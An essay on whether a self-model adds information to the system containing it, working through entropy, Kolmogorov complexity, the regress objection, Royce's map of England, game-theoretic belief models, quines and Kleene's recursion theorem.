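# Whether a self-model adds information to the system that contains it, and what follows for self-knowledge

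## Systems that contain a model of themselves

Some systems contain a model of themselves. One part of the system represents all or some of it, and other parts can consult that representation. A person uses such a model when she says how tall she is or guesses how she will behave at a party next week. A program can store a copy of its own source code and read it while running. An office can keep a staff list that includes the clerk who maintains it.

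An old worry about self-models is that a complete one would have to include itself, so it seems to need a model of the model, then a model of that, without end. One reply is that the model can have the same structure as the rest of the system. It then only repeats what is already there, adds no information and starts no regress. Whether this reply works, and what it would mean for self-knowledge, depends heavily on the meanings of "model", "same structure" and "information".

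### An eight-bit example

A system S that contains a model of itself has two parts: the self-model M, which represents all or part of S, and the rest, R. In a toy case, R is a row of eight cells that reads 10110010, and M is another row of eight cells, so S has sixteen cells. In the simplest version, M also reads 10110010.

Real systems seldom divide this neatly. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky considered dividing a person into general machinery that codes questions and decodes answers, and a region that holds the knowledge. He concluded that we should not expect a clean boundary, because some of the knowledge is built into the coding and decoding. The line between R and M is therefore an idealisation, though a harmless one in the toy example.

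Minsky also gives a usable definition of a model. Something is a model of a target, for a particular user, to the extent that the user can consult it and get right answers to his questions about the target. Suppose someone can see only M and wants to know how many 1s there are in R. He adds up M's cells, 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4, which is the right answer for R. The definition requires a user, either outside S or a process inside R, so a row of cells that nothing ever reads is not a model of anything.

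The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any account of representation to leave room for misrepresentation. If M reads 10110011, it is wrong about one of R's eight cells but is still a fairly good model of R. Representation also has a direction, so a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing without the wing representing the photograph. And a model need not be a copy. A single cell that records whether R holds an even number of 1s would be a model of R for anyone who cares only about that.

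An isomorphism is stricter. It matches the parts of two structures one to one and preserves the relations among them. Suppose each cell of R is matched with the cell in the same position in M, and the relations are "lies to the left of" and "holds the same digit as". Of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill M, exactly two preserve both relations: the copy, 10110010, and its complement, 01001101, in which every digit is flipped. If only the first relation has to be preserved, all 256 fillings qualify. So the claim that M is isomorphic to R has no definite meaning until we specify which relations count.

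Some writers use "model" and "isomorphic" almost interchangeably. Conant and Ashby proved, under assumptions they describe as very broad, that any regulator (a device that keeps another system in a desired state) that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. They concluded that good regulation requires making a model. But if M is isomorphic to R, then R is isomorphic to M, so nothing in the two rows of digits shows which is the model and which is the target. Something else must determine that, presumably how S uses them.

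*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) compares the two standard measures of information. Both give the length of a description in bits, but they describe different things.

Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify which state a system is in, given the probabilities of its states. The formula is H = Σ p · log₂(1/p), where the sum runs over the states and p is the probability of each. When all states are equally likely, H is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so if R is equally likely to hold any of its 256 patterns, H(R) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If R holds 10110010 half the time and the other 255 patterns share the remaining half equally, H(R) is about 5 bits. If R always holds 10110010, H(R) = 0, because an observer learns nothing new by reading it. Entropy is a property of the probability distribution over R's patterns,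 so a single string such as 10110010 has no entropy on its own.

Kolmogorov complexity, written K, does apply to a single string. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. One program for R is a print instruction followed by the eight digits, so K(10110010) ≤ 8 + c, where c is the length of the instruction. The value of c depends on the programming language, but Grünwald and Vitányi note that switching from one universal language to another changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. With only eight digits, that constant outweighs everything else, so for K the toy is best read as a stand-in for a row of eight million cells.

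The entropy of a source and the length of the shortest description of one of its messages can differ by any amount. Grünwald and Vitányi consider the set of all binary strings of length 9,999,999,999,999,999. If every string is equally likely, the entropy is that same number of bits, but the string of all 1s has a description of about 55 bits, consisting of the length in binary and the instruction "repeat 1". The entropy can also be the smaller of the two. Suppose a switch sets R to 10110010 or 01001101 with equal chance. The entropy is now log₂ 2 = 1 bit, but the shortest program that prints 10110010 is as long as it was before. More generally, a source with only two messages never has an entropy above 1 bit, however long and patternless the messages are.

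Kolmogorov illustrated the difference between entropy and Kolmogorov complexity (K) by noting that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply them to the information in a novel. A particular person or program seems more like the novel, because there is only one of it and no obvious population from which it was drawn at random. This makes K the more natural measure for some questions about self-models, although entropy is usually easier to calculate.

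### The regress objection

The worry about completeness runs in three steps.

1. A complete model of S must represent every part of S, and M is a part of S.
2. So M must represent M.
3. Whatever in M represents M is also a part of M, and M must represent that too. Either the series of models never ends, or M never has room for it.

The "never fits" version is easy to see in the toy. M has eight cells and S has sixteen, so M is eight cells short. If M has sixteen cells, S grows to 8 + 16 = 24, and if M has twenty-four, S grows to 32, so M is still eight cells short each time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, makes the point that "An agent can't fit inside its own head" about embedded agents, meaning agents that are part of the environment they reason about. Such an agent could capture its surroundings completely only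 if it also captured itself completely, and a self-model that thorough would take up as much room as the agent does.

In the "never ends" version, M still has eight cells but depicts S at half scale, with one cell for every two. The part of M that depicts M then has four cells, the part of those four that depicts the four has two, the next has one, and then the cells run out. On continuous paper the shrinking can go on forever, which is the point the philosopher Josiah Royce made by imagining a perfect map of England drawn on English soil.

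The same pattern appears in the foundations of quantum theory. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) describes a chain of observers in which a model of each one requires a further observer, and compares it with a naive argument about reproduction. In that argument, a system that reproduces itself would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, which would need its own copy in order to reproduce, and so on. But DNA reproduces without this regress because it has two complementary strands that each generate the other, so neither has to contain a copy of the whole. At least one argument of this form must then have a false premise, though it does not follow that the argument about models fails in the same place.

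One response is to accept the regress but deny that it does any harm. In *Ask LW*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the poster reports a friend's claim that no physical system can understand itself, since it would have to use its own resources to do so. In reply, the poster imagines a much larger "co-brain" that perceives everything the original brain does, then a co-co-brain that perceives the co-brain, and so on to any depth. He calls a brain that permits this "ω-self-aware" (ω is the symbol for the first infinite number), and argues that nobody denies we understand the natural numbers merely because we have not written them all down. But at every finite stage, the outermost brain has no model of itself. The construction shows that a larger layer can observe any given layer, whereas the friend was asking about a single system using its own resources. For that case, the construction if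 anything supports the friend's claim.

The objection applies only to self-models that must be complete, and ordinary ones leave things out. Minsky observed that a machine's model of itself could be very much simplified, and that the model inside that model could be empty. He did think people need more than one level. A man can consult his model of himself to say how tall he is, but to say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe that model, and for this he needs a model of it. This requires only two or three levels, so there is no infinite regress.

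It also assumes that M uses a separate piece of itself to represent each piece of S. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, cast doubt on that assumption. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses a theorem about such programs to argue that any system capable of universal computation can hold a complete description of itself.

Besides limited size, a self-model's influence on the system that contains it can prevent it from being accurate. Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and then build so as to prove it wrong. The map will be false however large it is. The same problem arises in the toy example if the first cell of R is connected to M so that it always takes the opposite value to the one M gives for it. A correct M would then need a digit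 equal to one minus itself. Neither 0 nor 1 meets that condition, so M would be wrong even if it had unlimited room.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of self-models often treat three questions as one.

*Does the self-model M add bits to an outsider's description of the system S?* Suppose an engineer has to write down the complete state of S and has already written down R, everything in S except M. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity measure how much more she must write to cover M. If she can work M out from R, she need write nothing more, and M is redundant. That amount does not depend on whether S knows or understands anything.

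*Can M cover the whole of S, itself included?* This is the question raised by the regress objection. An M that copies R perfectly accounts for only eight of the sixteen cells in S, so showing that M can be isomorphic to the rest of the system does not show that it can be a complete model of the system. The answer also depends on what "the whole" includes. Minsky saw no paradox in a machine having a model of itself that is complete in all detail, and held that with enough memory it could examine every detail of some earlier, recorded state. He thought it could not analyse each of its steps as it takes them, because it would never get past the first.

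Whether having M lets S know anything it could not otherwise know is a question about S's own position, and counting bits may not settle it. Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI point out that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions of its world and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. They call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. On the engineer's count, those consequences add nothing because the laws and starting conditions already fix them, but the agent still does not have them.

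The friend in *Ask LW* conflates the question about reach with the question about knowledge when he infers a limit on understanding from limited resources. Two of the replies separate them. One commenter asks what difference the friend sees between understanding a thing and being able to specify it fully. Another grants that no physical system can simulate itself at full resolution but denies that this matters much, since the gas laws give a better understanding of a gas than a simulation of every particle would. If that is right, S could know a good deal about itself from an M that covers very little of it, and M could list every cell without helping S understand itself any better.

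There are four positions on these questions. According to the redundancy argument, M can be isomorphic to R, so a description of R is in effect also a description of M, and including M adds no information and starts no regress. The regress objection is that a complete self-model is impossible, whether or not M adds information. A third position is that M may be redundant but still makes facts usable that S, with limited time and computing power, could not have extracted from R. A fourth is that even a perfect copy of oneself is not enough for self-knowledge, because S would also need the self-locating information that the thing M describes is S.

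## The argument that an isomorphic self-model adds no information

In the *Ask LW* thread, the poster's tower of brains depends on a premise he mentions only in passing. He expects the neural structures that let one layer perceive the layer beneath to work the same way at every level. If he is right, a description of the original brain and one rule for adding a layer are enough to describe the whole tower. One reply goes further and suggests that any system with a single level of self-awareness might already have all of them. Another commenter proposes dropping the tower and making the co-brain a program that can print its own code in as much detail as anyone might demand. The poster accepts this but reports that the original argument still hasn't convinced his friend.

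The redundancy argument is a reconstruction of what people in the thread suggest, which is that if the layers repeat one another, an outsider who has described one has nearly described them all. Nobody in the thread claims that a self-model can be isomorphic to the rest of the system and therefore adds no information.

### Two steps

Suppose that R fixes M. In other words, there is some rule f such that M = f(R), so anyone who knows R and f can work out M. For entropy, the relevant identity is

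H(R, M) = H(R) + H(M | R),

where H(R, M) is the entropy of the two parts together and H(M | R) is the average number of further bits that someone who already knows R needs in order to specify M. If M = f(R) and she knows f, she needs none, so H(R, M) = H(R).

For Kolmogorov complexity, the result is an inequality:

K(R, M) ≤ K(R) + K(f) + O(1).

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on R or f. The inequality holds because a single program can run the shortest program that prints R, run the shortest program for f on its output, and print both results. The constant covers the instructions that join the two programs, provided each program marks its own end. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, proved a closely related theorem that, for any fixed procedure, the complexity of the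 output exceeds the complexity of the input by at most a constant. "Print the input twice" is a fixed procedure, so its instructions are the same length whether R has eight cells or eight million.

The isomorphism then makes f short and reversible. In the eight-cell example, under the stricter standard, M could only be the copy of R or its complement, so an engineer who knows R needs at most one more bit to tell which it is. She can also recover R from M. If M is the copy, the string 10110010 describes both rows, and "R, and a copy of it" describes the whole of S.

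The same kind of phrase covers further layers. Suppose S also contains a model of M, a model of that model and so on, each a copy of the one before. "R, and a thousand copies of it" takes only about ten bits more than "R, and a copy of it", because the number can be written in ten bits. Chaitin's example is a million repetitions of the pattern 000101, which fill six million cells but take one short sentence to specify. Even "R, and copies without end" is a finite description. So an endless series of models need not contain infinite information, which is the argument's reply to the regress objection.

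That answer works for the engineer outside S, but it is less clear that it works for M. If M is 10110010, it matches both R and itself. But nothing in M corresponds to the words "and a copy of it", because M leaves out the fact that S has two rows and how they are connected. Adding this information would take only a few bits, but M would then no longer be a copy of R.

### A thousand random bits

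A larger example shows how much various imperfect copies cost. Let R have 1,000 cells, and fill them by tossing a fair coin. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one result in a million has a description that short. The engineer should therefore expect to spend about 1,000 bits on R whatever method she uses. (She would have trouble proving that a particular R has no shorter description. Chaitin showed that a proof of this kind needs about as many bits of axioms as the string has digits.)

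Suppose M also has 1,000 cells. The table shows how many bits M adds to the 1,000 she has already used.

| What M contains | Bits added |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of R | A short instruction |
| R with every digit flipped | A short instruction |
| R with each digit flipped with a 3% chance | About 194 |
| R as it was a minute ago, if 10 of its 1,000 bits are replaced each second | About 600 |
| The digits of R in an arbitrary, unknown order | Up to about 995 |
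| 1,000 fresh coin tosses | About 1,000 |

The figure for the 3% error rate comes from the entropy formula, applied to each cell and multiplied by 1,000:

1,000 × (0.03 × log₂(1/0.03) + 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97)) ≈ 194.

With about 30 wrong cells, that is roughly 6.5 bits per error, even though a cell holds only one bit. Most of the bits specify where the errors are.

Raising the error rate increases the number of bits M adds only until the rate reaches 50%. At that rate, M is no better than fresh coin tosses and adds the full 1,000 bits. At 100%, every digit in M is wrong, but M adds almost nothing because "the opposite of R" specifies it exactly. The number of added bits therefore measures how hard M is to predict from R, not how wrong M is.

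The scrambled copy is the most awkward case for the argument, because M then contains exactly the same digits as R in a different order. If about 500 of them are 1s, there are about 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to arrange them in a row. An engineer who knows R but not the order therefore needs up to 995 bits to specify M, or fewer if the order has a short description, such as back to front. That maximum is only about five bits less than she would need for fresh coin tosses, because she can learn from R only how many 1s to expect. Yet this M still meets a loose standard of isomorphism, since its cells can be matched one to one with cells of R that hold the same digit. It is even a perfect model of R for Minsky's kind of user, if the user only wants to know the number of 1s. Isomorphism to R therefore makes M redundant only if the matching is also easy to state.

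In the delayed copy, R gains ten new random digits at one end each second and loses ten old ones at the other. After a minute, R has lost 600 of the digits that M still holds, and after 100 seconds it has lost all of them.

M therefore adds bits only where it differs from R in a way that no short rule predicts. Errors, delays, records of past states and arbitrary encodings can all have this effect, but they are not equally bad. The 194 bits for the errors carry no information about R. The 600 bits in the delayed copy record what R used to contain, which S may well need and could not get from R. But if M is meant to represent the present state of S, adding a lot of information is a sign that it does so badly.

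### When the argument holds

The calculation for the exact copy relies on five conditions. Some make M redundant, and others are needed for M to describe R at all.

The argument first requires that R determine M. Suppose an office's staff list gives each person's room and joining date. An auditor can reconstruct the room numbers by walking round the building. If no other record of the joining dates survives, she cannot reconstruct those, so the list adds them to any description of the office. R need not have caused M, however. If a manufacturer stamped R and M separately from one template, M would still add nothing.

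The rule f that produces M from R must also be simple. Without this requirement, the first condition means very little for Kolmogorov complexity, because every possible M is f(R) for some f. For example, f could be "whatever R contains, print this particular string". K(f) is then about as large as K(M), and the inequality implies only that describing R and M together takes no more bits than describing each separately.

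Entropy can fail to count the bits needed to specify an arbitrary encoding. Suppose a factory builds many systems, each with its own random R, and wires every one so that M holds the digits of R in the same patternless order. Across all the systems, H(M | R) = 0, because the order never varies. But an engineer who has a single unit and no wiring diagram needs up to 995 bits to specify its M given R. She could instead write out the order itself, which takes about 8,530 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to order 1,000 cells). That takes fewer bits in total once she has nine units to describe. An arbitrary encoding thus adds a fixed number of bits, which looks negligible for a large population of systems and very large for one individual. Both measures also leave out running time, so f can be short and still take an impractically long time to compute.

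M also needs enough capacity. If M has only 500 cells and they hold every second digit of R, M is still a function of R and still adds no information. But it is not isomorphic to R, and someone who can see only M is missing 500 bits. So the first step of the argument holds, but the second fails. A smaller M can still hold all the information in R if R has a pattern. For example, 500 cells would be enough if R consisted of the same 500 digits twice.

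Two commenters in *Ask LW* rely on outside help to get round limits on capacity. One points out that people already use pen and paper for problems too big to hold in their heads, and another thinks that a person could emulate herself given enough computer hardware. *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot that copies its own program onto a board outside its body to gain complete low-level knowledge of itself without a regress. These aids add capacity, but they also change which system is under discussion. The copy is outside S if S is the robot alone, and it covers only part of S if S also includes the board.

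The accounting must also include the machinery that reads M. Suppose a 200-bit program in S looks things up in M. If the engineer counts that program as part of R, she has already counted its bits when she comes to M, and an exact copy of the data adds almost nothing. If she counts it as part of the self-model, the self-model adds 200 bits. Either choice is acceptable, but a working self-model needs a reader, so it requires at least as many bits as its reader does. The same applies to the scrambled copy. If the reader is counted in R and contains a table for unscrambling M, then R fixes M by a simple rule and M is redundant, but only because the 8,530 bits are now in R.

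If R includes the reader, an M that copies only the 1,000 data cells no longer matches all of R. A larger M could also copy the reader, but there may be a limit to how far this can go. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) proved a theorem about systems with a "meta-level" component that observes, represents or controls the system. They found that giving this component more capabilities cannot, even in principle, produce a complete representation of the whole system. They used a generic model of physical interactions, so the result does not depend on whether the system is a brain or a computer. The result limits what M can cover, but it is compatible with M adding no bits.

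Finally, something has to keep M current. If M lags behind R, the extra information needed to specify M from R depends on how R changes. If R is a counter that increases by one each second and M is two seconds behind, "R minus two" specifies M, so the delay adds almost nothing. If R changes at random, as in the table, the amount grows with every second of delay. R may also change while M is copying it. Suppose a four-digit binary counter moves from 0111 to 1000 just after M has copied its first digit. M then reads 0000, which is neither the old value nor the new one. An engineer who knows the counter's history can work out what happened from when the change occurred, but someone who relies on M will think the counter is at zero.

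### A parallel in game theory

Game theorists face a version of this problem whenever they write down what the players in a game know, because the players may or may not know what the theorist has written. The standard model starts from a list of possible states of the world. Each player has an information partition, which groups together the states that the player cannot tell apart. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and Ann looks at it but Bob does not. The two states are heads and tails. Ann's partition puts them in separate groups, and Bob's puts them in the same group.

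In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) argues that Bob cannot be uncertain about Ann's partition. Bob may not know what Ann knows, in this case whether the coin shows heads. But a full description of a state includes a list of the other states that Ann cannot distinguish from it. If Bob were unsure about that list, the description would be incomplete, and the theorist would have to split the state into several. Aumann calls this a tautology rather than an assumption, and compares the descriptions of the states to "a kind of code book or dictionary".

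Suppose, in the coin example, that Bob thinks there is an even chance that Ann did not look. The theorist must now split the two states into four: heads and Ann looked, heads and she did not, and the same two for tails. If all four are equally likely, the entropy of the state rises from 1 bit to 2. After the split, Ann's partition is again a fixed part of the model, and Bob's knowledge of it adds nothing to the description. This is the redundancy argument with the full description of the state as R. Redundancy can be easy to get because Aumann's theorist may enlarge R until it fixes everything that the players could be uncertain about, just as the engineer can make a scrambled M redundant by putting the decoding table in R.

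Aumann made the claim informally. In his model, players know events, which are sets of states, and a partition is not an event, so "Bob knows Ann's partition" has only its everyday meaning. He added that the claim affects only how his results are interpreted, not the results themselves, because each player decides from his own partition and prior probabilities.

Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model Itself?*, gives a formal test. He treats a player's beliefs as a function that assigns a set of beliefs to each state, and calls someone certain of that function if, at every state, she believes whatever is true of its value there. When beliefs are always true, a player is certain of her own function exactly when she is introspective, meaning that she knows both what she knows and what she does not know. Players whose beliefs are always true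 can be certain of one another's functions only if they all have the same beliefs, which is a much more demanding condition. Ann and Bob do not meet it, since only Ann knows which way up the coin is.

The test requires more than Aumann claimed, so this result does not refute him. Bob knows the rule, which is that Ann knows whichever side is showing, but he does not know what the rule yields on this occasion. Aumann expressly allowed for that. In the redundancy argument's terms, Bob has f but lacks part of R, so he cannot compute f(R). M can therefore be redundant for an engineer who has all of R and still give new information to someone inside the system who has only part of it.

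Aumann's procedure of splitting states may never end, because the players have beliefs about the world, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, survey attempts to build a model that contains every level. The process ends if the beliefs at some level determine all the later ones. Several theorists have shown that this happens under suitable mathematical assumptions, for instance about how probabilities behave. Others have shown that in some settings, including certain models of knowledge, new beliefs keep appearing at every level.

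Brandenburger and Keisler's own theorem concerns what the players can believe about each other. They say that a player *assumes* something if it is her strongest belief about the other player, which implies all her others about that player. They consider this configuration: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

In this configuration, Ann believes that Bob assumes precisely that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then as she sees it his assumption is right, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what Bob assumes about her is false, so as she sees it his assumption is wrong, and she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no model can contain the configuration.

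The theorem turns this into a general limit. Call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in some state, there is a state in which the other player assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which describes the states and which of them each player considers possible, using "all", "some", "and" and "not". Every model therefore has a hole, a statement that is true of one player in some state but that the other never assumes. They narrow it down to one of six short statements.

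Part of the difficulty resembles the self-model's lack of capacity. If Ann and Bob have three states each, there are seven non-empty sets of Bob's states that Ann might assume, but each of her three states can assume only one. Lack of capacity isn't the full explanation, though, because Brandenburger and Keisler show that when both players have infinitely many states, there are complete models for a language of ordinary size that describes everything except the players' beliefs about each other. The difficulty returns when the language can also describe those beliefs. Similarly, an M that copies R perfectly runs into difficulty only when it must also describe itself.

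The result is narrower than the paradox alone suggests. Complete models exist if the players only have to believe each statement, rather than assume it. They also exist for a language with no word for "not". Forbidding self-reference may not be enough to avoid the problem, because Başkent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox*, constructs a related paradox without self-reference for infinitary players.

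None of this shows that beliefs about beliefs add bits to the theorist's description. Brandenburger and Keisler can write down a model in full, including its holes. Their worry is that the players should have the same tools as the theorist, and that players who do can think about some statements that they cannot assume. The theorem is therefore evidence only about what a model can cover from the inside.

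It also needs two players who each have beliefs about the other, although Brandenburger and Keisler mention a one-player impossibility result by Huynh and Szentes. If only Ann has to be able to assume every statement about Bob, a complete model is easy to build. When Bob has three states, Ann needs seven, one for each non-empty set of Bob's states. The simple version of the self-model is one-sided in the same way, since M represents R but R does not represent M. A closer analogue of Ann and Bob would be a system in which R also contains beliefs about M, such as an estimate of M's accuracy.

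## Whether a finite system can hold a complete description of itself

M can add no bits to a description of S without covering the whole of S. In the eight-cell toy, M is a perfect copy of R, but no part of M corresponds to M itself. The best-known argument that no self-model can cover the whole of the system that contains it uses a map of England that Josiah Royce imagined at the end of the nineteenth century.

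### A map of England in England

Royce described the map in the *Supplementary Essay* to his Gifford Lectures of 1898–1900. Someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws on it a map of the country so exact that every detail of the surface has its own counterpart on the map. The map is now one of those details, so it has to contain a smaller map of itself, which has to contain a smaller one, and so on without end. An observer who found a last map, with no map inside it, would know that the map-maker's resources had failed and that the map of England was imperfect.

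Steinhart (2012), in *Royce's Model of the Absolute*, simplifies England to a square crossed by two roads, with a map of the country in the lower right quadrant. The first map is half as wide as the country, and each map contains another half its own width, continuing towards the bottom right-hand corner. If the country is 500 kilometres wide, the tenth map is about 500 metres wide and the fifty-second is about as wide as a hydrogen atom, so a country made of atoms has no room for many more.

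Royce admitted that nobody could build such a map, but the idea interested him because a single short plan, to map England exactly within England, implies an infinite series. He did not mean the example as a proof that self-representation is absurd. He thought that a self in its "complete expression" would have the same structure, though he did not apply this to our mental life from one instant to the next.

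The regress objection gets its force from mathematics he borrowed from Richard Dedekind. Dedekind called a system infinite if its elements can be matched one to one with the elements of a part that leaves something out. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because every number n can be matched with 2n, which leaves out the odd numbers. The same matching fails for the numbers from 1 to 10, because they include only five even numbers and 6 has no partner. No finite system can be matched one to one with such a part. The regress objection is therefore correct about every finite system if a complete self-model needs a separate counterpart for every part of S.

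Dedekind argued that the realm of his own thoughts was an infinite system. He matched each thought with the further thought that it could be an object of his thinking, and noted that some things he could think about, such as his own ego, were not such further thoughts. His argument concerns everything that *could* be an object of his thought, so it does not show that he ever held infinitely many thoughts at once.

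Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, apply the finite version to agents. Their character Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind because he is not part of it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This is why they say an agent can't fit inside its own head.

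Many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, which is possible only because they have infinitely many points. Each copy leaves out some of the fractal but still has as many points as the whole. In a finite structure, a part that leaves something out has fewer elements than the whole, so fractals don't show that a finite agent could contain a perfect picture of a world larger than itself. The half-scale model in the eight-cell toy ran out of cells for this reason, and a computer's finite memory would run out in the same way.

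However, the fractal points to a better reply, which is that a description can be complete without having a separate counterpart for every part of its target. "A square with two roads and a half-size copy of the whole in the lower right quadrant" describes Steinhart's entire England, including the endless maps, in seventeen words.

Compression can work for finite systems too. Suppose S has 1,000 cells, M occupies 100 of them, and the other 900 alternate between 0 and 1. M has plenty of room to describe those 900 cells. To describe all of S, M must also describe its own 100. It can't list their contents, because the regress would start again, so it needs some way to refer to them.

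This will not work for every S, because M has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings and the other cells have 2⁹⁰⁰. Whatever code it uses, M can correctly describe at most one in 2⁸⁰⁰ of the possible arrangements of the other cells. A small self-model can therefore be complete only if its code happens to suit the system that contains it.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own text. This is trivial in some programming languages. The tutorial *Self Aware Programs* gives the example of GWBasic, an old language in which the program "10 List" prints itself because "List" displays whatever program is in memory. Without such a command, a program can't print itself just by putting its text in quotation marks and printing it, because the program also contains the word "print" and the quotation marks, so it is always longer than the text it prints. The solution is to use the quoted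 text more than once.

Here is how to build a quine in plain English, for a clerk who does exactly what the first line asks. The starting point is an instruction and some text for it to act on:

```
Write out the next line without its quotation marks:
"The cat sat on the mat."
```

The clerk writes a sentence about a cat, which is nothing like the program. A better choice for the second line is a copy of the first:

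```
Write out the next line without its quotation marks:
"Write out the next line without its quotation marks:"
```

Now the clerk writes the first line of the program and stops. The second line is missing from his page, but it differs from the first only in having quotation marks. He can produce it from the same text if we give him one more instruction, which we have to add to both lines:

```
Write out the next line without its quotation marks, then again with them:
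"Write out the next line without its quotation marks, then again with them:"
```

This time the clerk writes the thirteen words without quotation marks, then writes them again on a new line in quotation marks. His page matches the program exactly.

The first line is the program's code and the second is its data. The data are a copy of the code, and the clerk uses them twice, first to stand for the code and then to stand for themselves. A living cell similarly uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins and also copies it for the next cell.

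If we call the first line R and the second M, the program is a working version of "R, and a copy of it". In the eight-cell toy, M could not record that S had a second row without ceasing to be a copy of R. The quine avoids this problem because R contains the words "then again with them", so M contains them too as a copy of R. M does not need to contain a smaller M, so no regress starts. The quine is also consistent with Dedekind's rule about finite systems, because each of M's thirteen words represents two of the program's twenty-six.

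The second line can also serve as a model in Minsky's sense, as something that a user can consult to get right answers:

```
Count the words in the next line and double the result:
"Count the words in the next line and double the result:"
```

The clerk counts the eleven words in one half of the program and answers twenty-two, which is the correct number for the whole program.

Both programs need the clerk, who is not part of the text. A programmer could write the clerk's rules for following instructions into both lines. This would make the program longer without starting a regress, but something would still have to carry out those rules.

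Demski and Garrabrant themselves use quining later in the same article, where they give source code for a toy agent and a toy universe that refer to each other. So their claim about Emmy is best read as being about storing a detailed model of a world much larger than she is, and it does not rule out programs that contain their own code.

### The recursion theorem

Kleene's recursion theorem shows that the method behind quines works for any computable procedure. If f(x, y) is a computable procedure, where x is the text of a program and y is some other input, then there is a program c such that, for every y, running c on y gives the same result as f(c, y).

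A programmer can write a program that takes its own source code as an extra input, and the theorem guarantees an equivalent program that doesn't need the extra input. If f(x, y) = x, then c is a quine. *Self Aware Programs* also describes a program that prints its own code backwards if the code is longer than the input, and otherwise prints the collected works of Shakespeare.

The proof relies on the fact that a program can build an input into the text of another program. Suppose program p begins by asking the user for two inputs. Let s(p, x) be the text of p with the first request replaced by "let the first input be x". Running s(p, x) on y then gives the same result as running p on x and y.

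1. Let b be a program that takes inputs x and y and computes f(s(x, x), y). Here s(x, x) is program x with its own text built in.
2. Let c = s(b, b), which is b with its own text built in.
3. Running c on y is the same as running b on b and y. By the definition of b, the result is f(s(b, b), y). Since s(b, b) is c, this equals f(c, y).

The commands in b correspond to the first line of the clerk's program, and the built-in copy of b corresponds to the quoted line. If b is long and has no pattern to exploit, c is about twice as long as b. In the "never fits" version of the regress objection, M remained eight cells short however much it grew, because each new cell of M needed another cell to represent it. c avoids this because its built-in text represents both b and itself, so doubling is enough.

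Karl Svozil applies the theorem to physics in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*. If we number all programs, the theorem implies that some program outputs its own number on every input. A deterministic physical system capable of universal computation can run that program, and Svozil concludes that such a system can contain a complete theory of itself.

That conclusion needs an extra step. A laptop that runs a quine prints the quine's text and nothing about the laptop's battery. To make it print a description of the laptop, someone would first have to write the laptop's design into f. The theorem then guarantees that adding a description of the program itself causes no regress. Svozil accepts that finding a complete theory of a system is a separate problem, since no general method can work out a system's rules from its behaviour. He also denies that a system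 with a complete theory of itself could predict everything it will do.

*Machine Self-Reference*, by John Case, describes a robot that reads its own program in a mirror. The robot has a transparent front and stands between the mirror and a board that can expand as needed. It corrects for the reversal and copies the program onto the board. It can then use the text in any computation. For programs without a mirror, Case recommends a mechanism like the one single-celled organisms use to replicate.

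An important advantage of the mirror is that the robot could copy its new program if someone altered the old one. But if someone changed "Write" to "Type" in the first line of the clerk's program, the quoted line would still begin with "Write", and the clerk's page would no longer match the program. A quine's description of itself is correct because of how its author built it, and the quine doesn't update that description if someone changes the program.

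It is still unclear how useful it is for a program to have access to its own code. *Self Aware Programs* calls such access pretty useless in practice, though valuable in mathematical logic. Case thinks it may matter for artificial intelligence. He reports a result from James Royer's doctoral work that neither self-reference nor "if–then–else" can be built from the other alone, but together they can build any control structure, meaning any way of directing the order of a program's steps.

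### Source code and running state

A quine prints its source code, but not the state of the computer running it, such as the contents of memory and registers. Many questions about a system concern its state. A person cannot learn from her genome why she is in a bad mood this morning. An engineer who wants to know why a neural network misread a photograph needs the network's learned parameters as well as the code that defines how the network uses them.

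One reply to this complaint is that every description leaves something out. Below the registers are voltages, and below those are electrons and quarks, so if an omission disqualifies a quine, it disqualifies every other description too. This is partly right, but while a programmer can safely ignore the underlying physics, anyone who wants to follow a program step by step has to know what the registers contain.

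Learned parameters can count as either program text or state. If they no longer change, a programmer can treat them as part of the program's text, and the recursion theorem applies to them. The self-description then requires a second copy of the parameters, or at least a compressed one. If the network continues to learn while it runs, its parameters are part of its state.

A program does not always need a stored model of its state, because it may be able to read that state directly. Most programming languages let a program read its own variables. A program with 1,000 memory cells can answer the question "What is in cell 417?" by reading cell 417, and it can do this for almost any cell without having an M. In the 1970s, Richard Laing designed automata that carried no complete description of themselves and reproduced by examining their own parts and building a copy from what they found.

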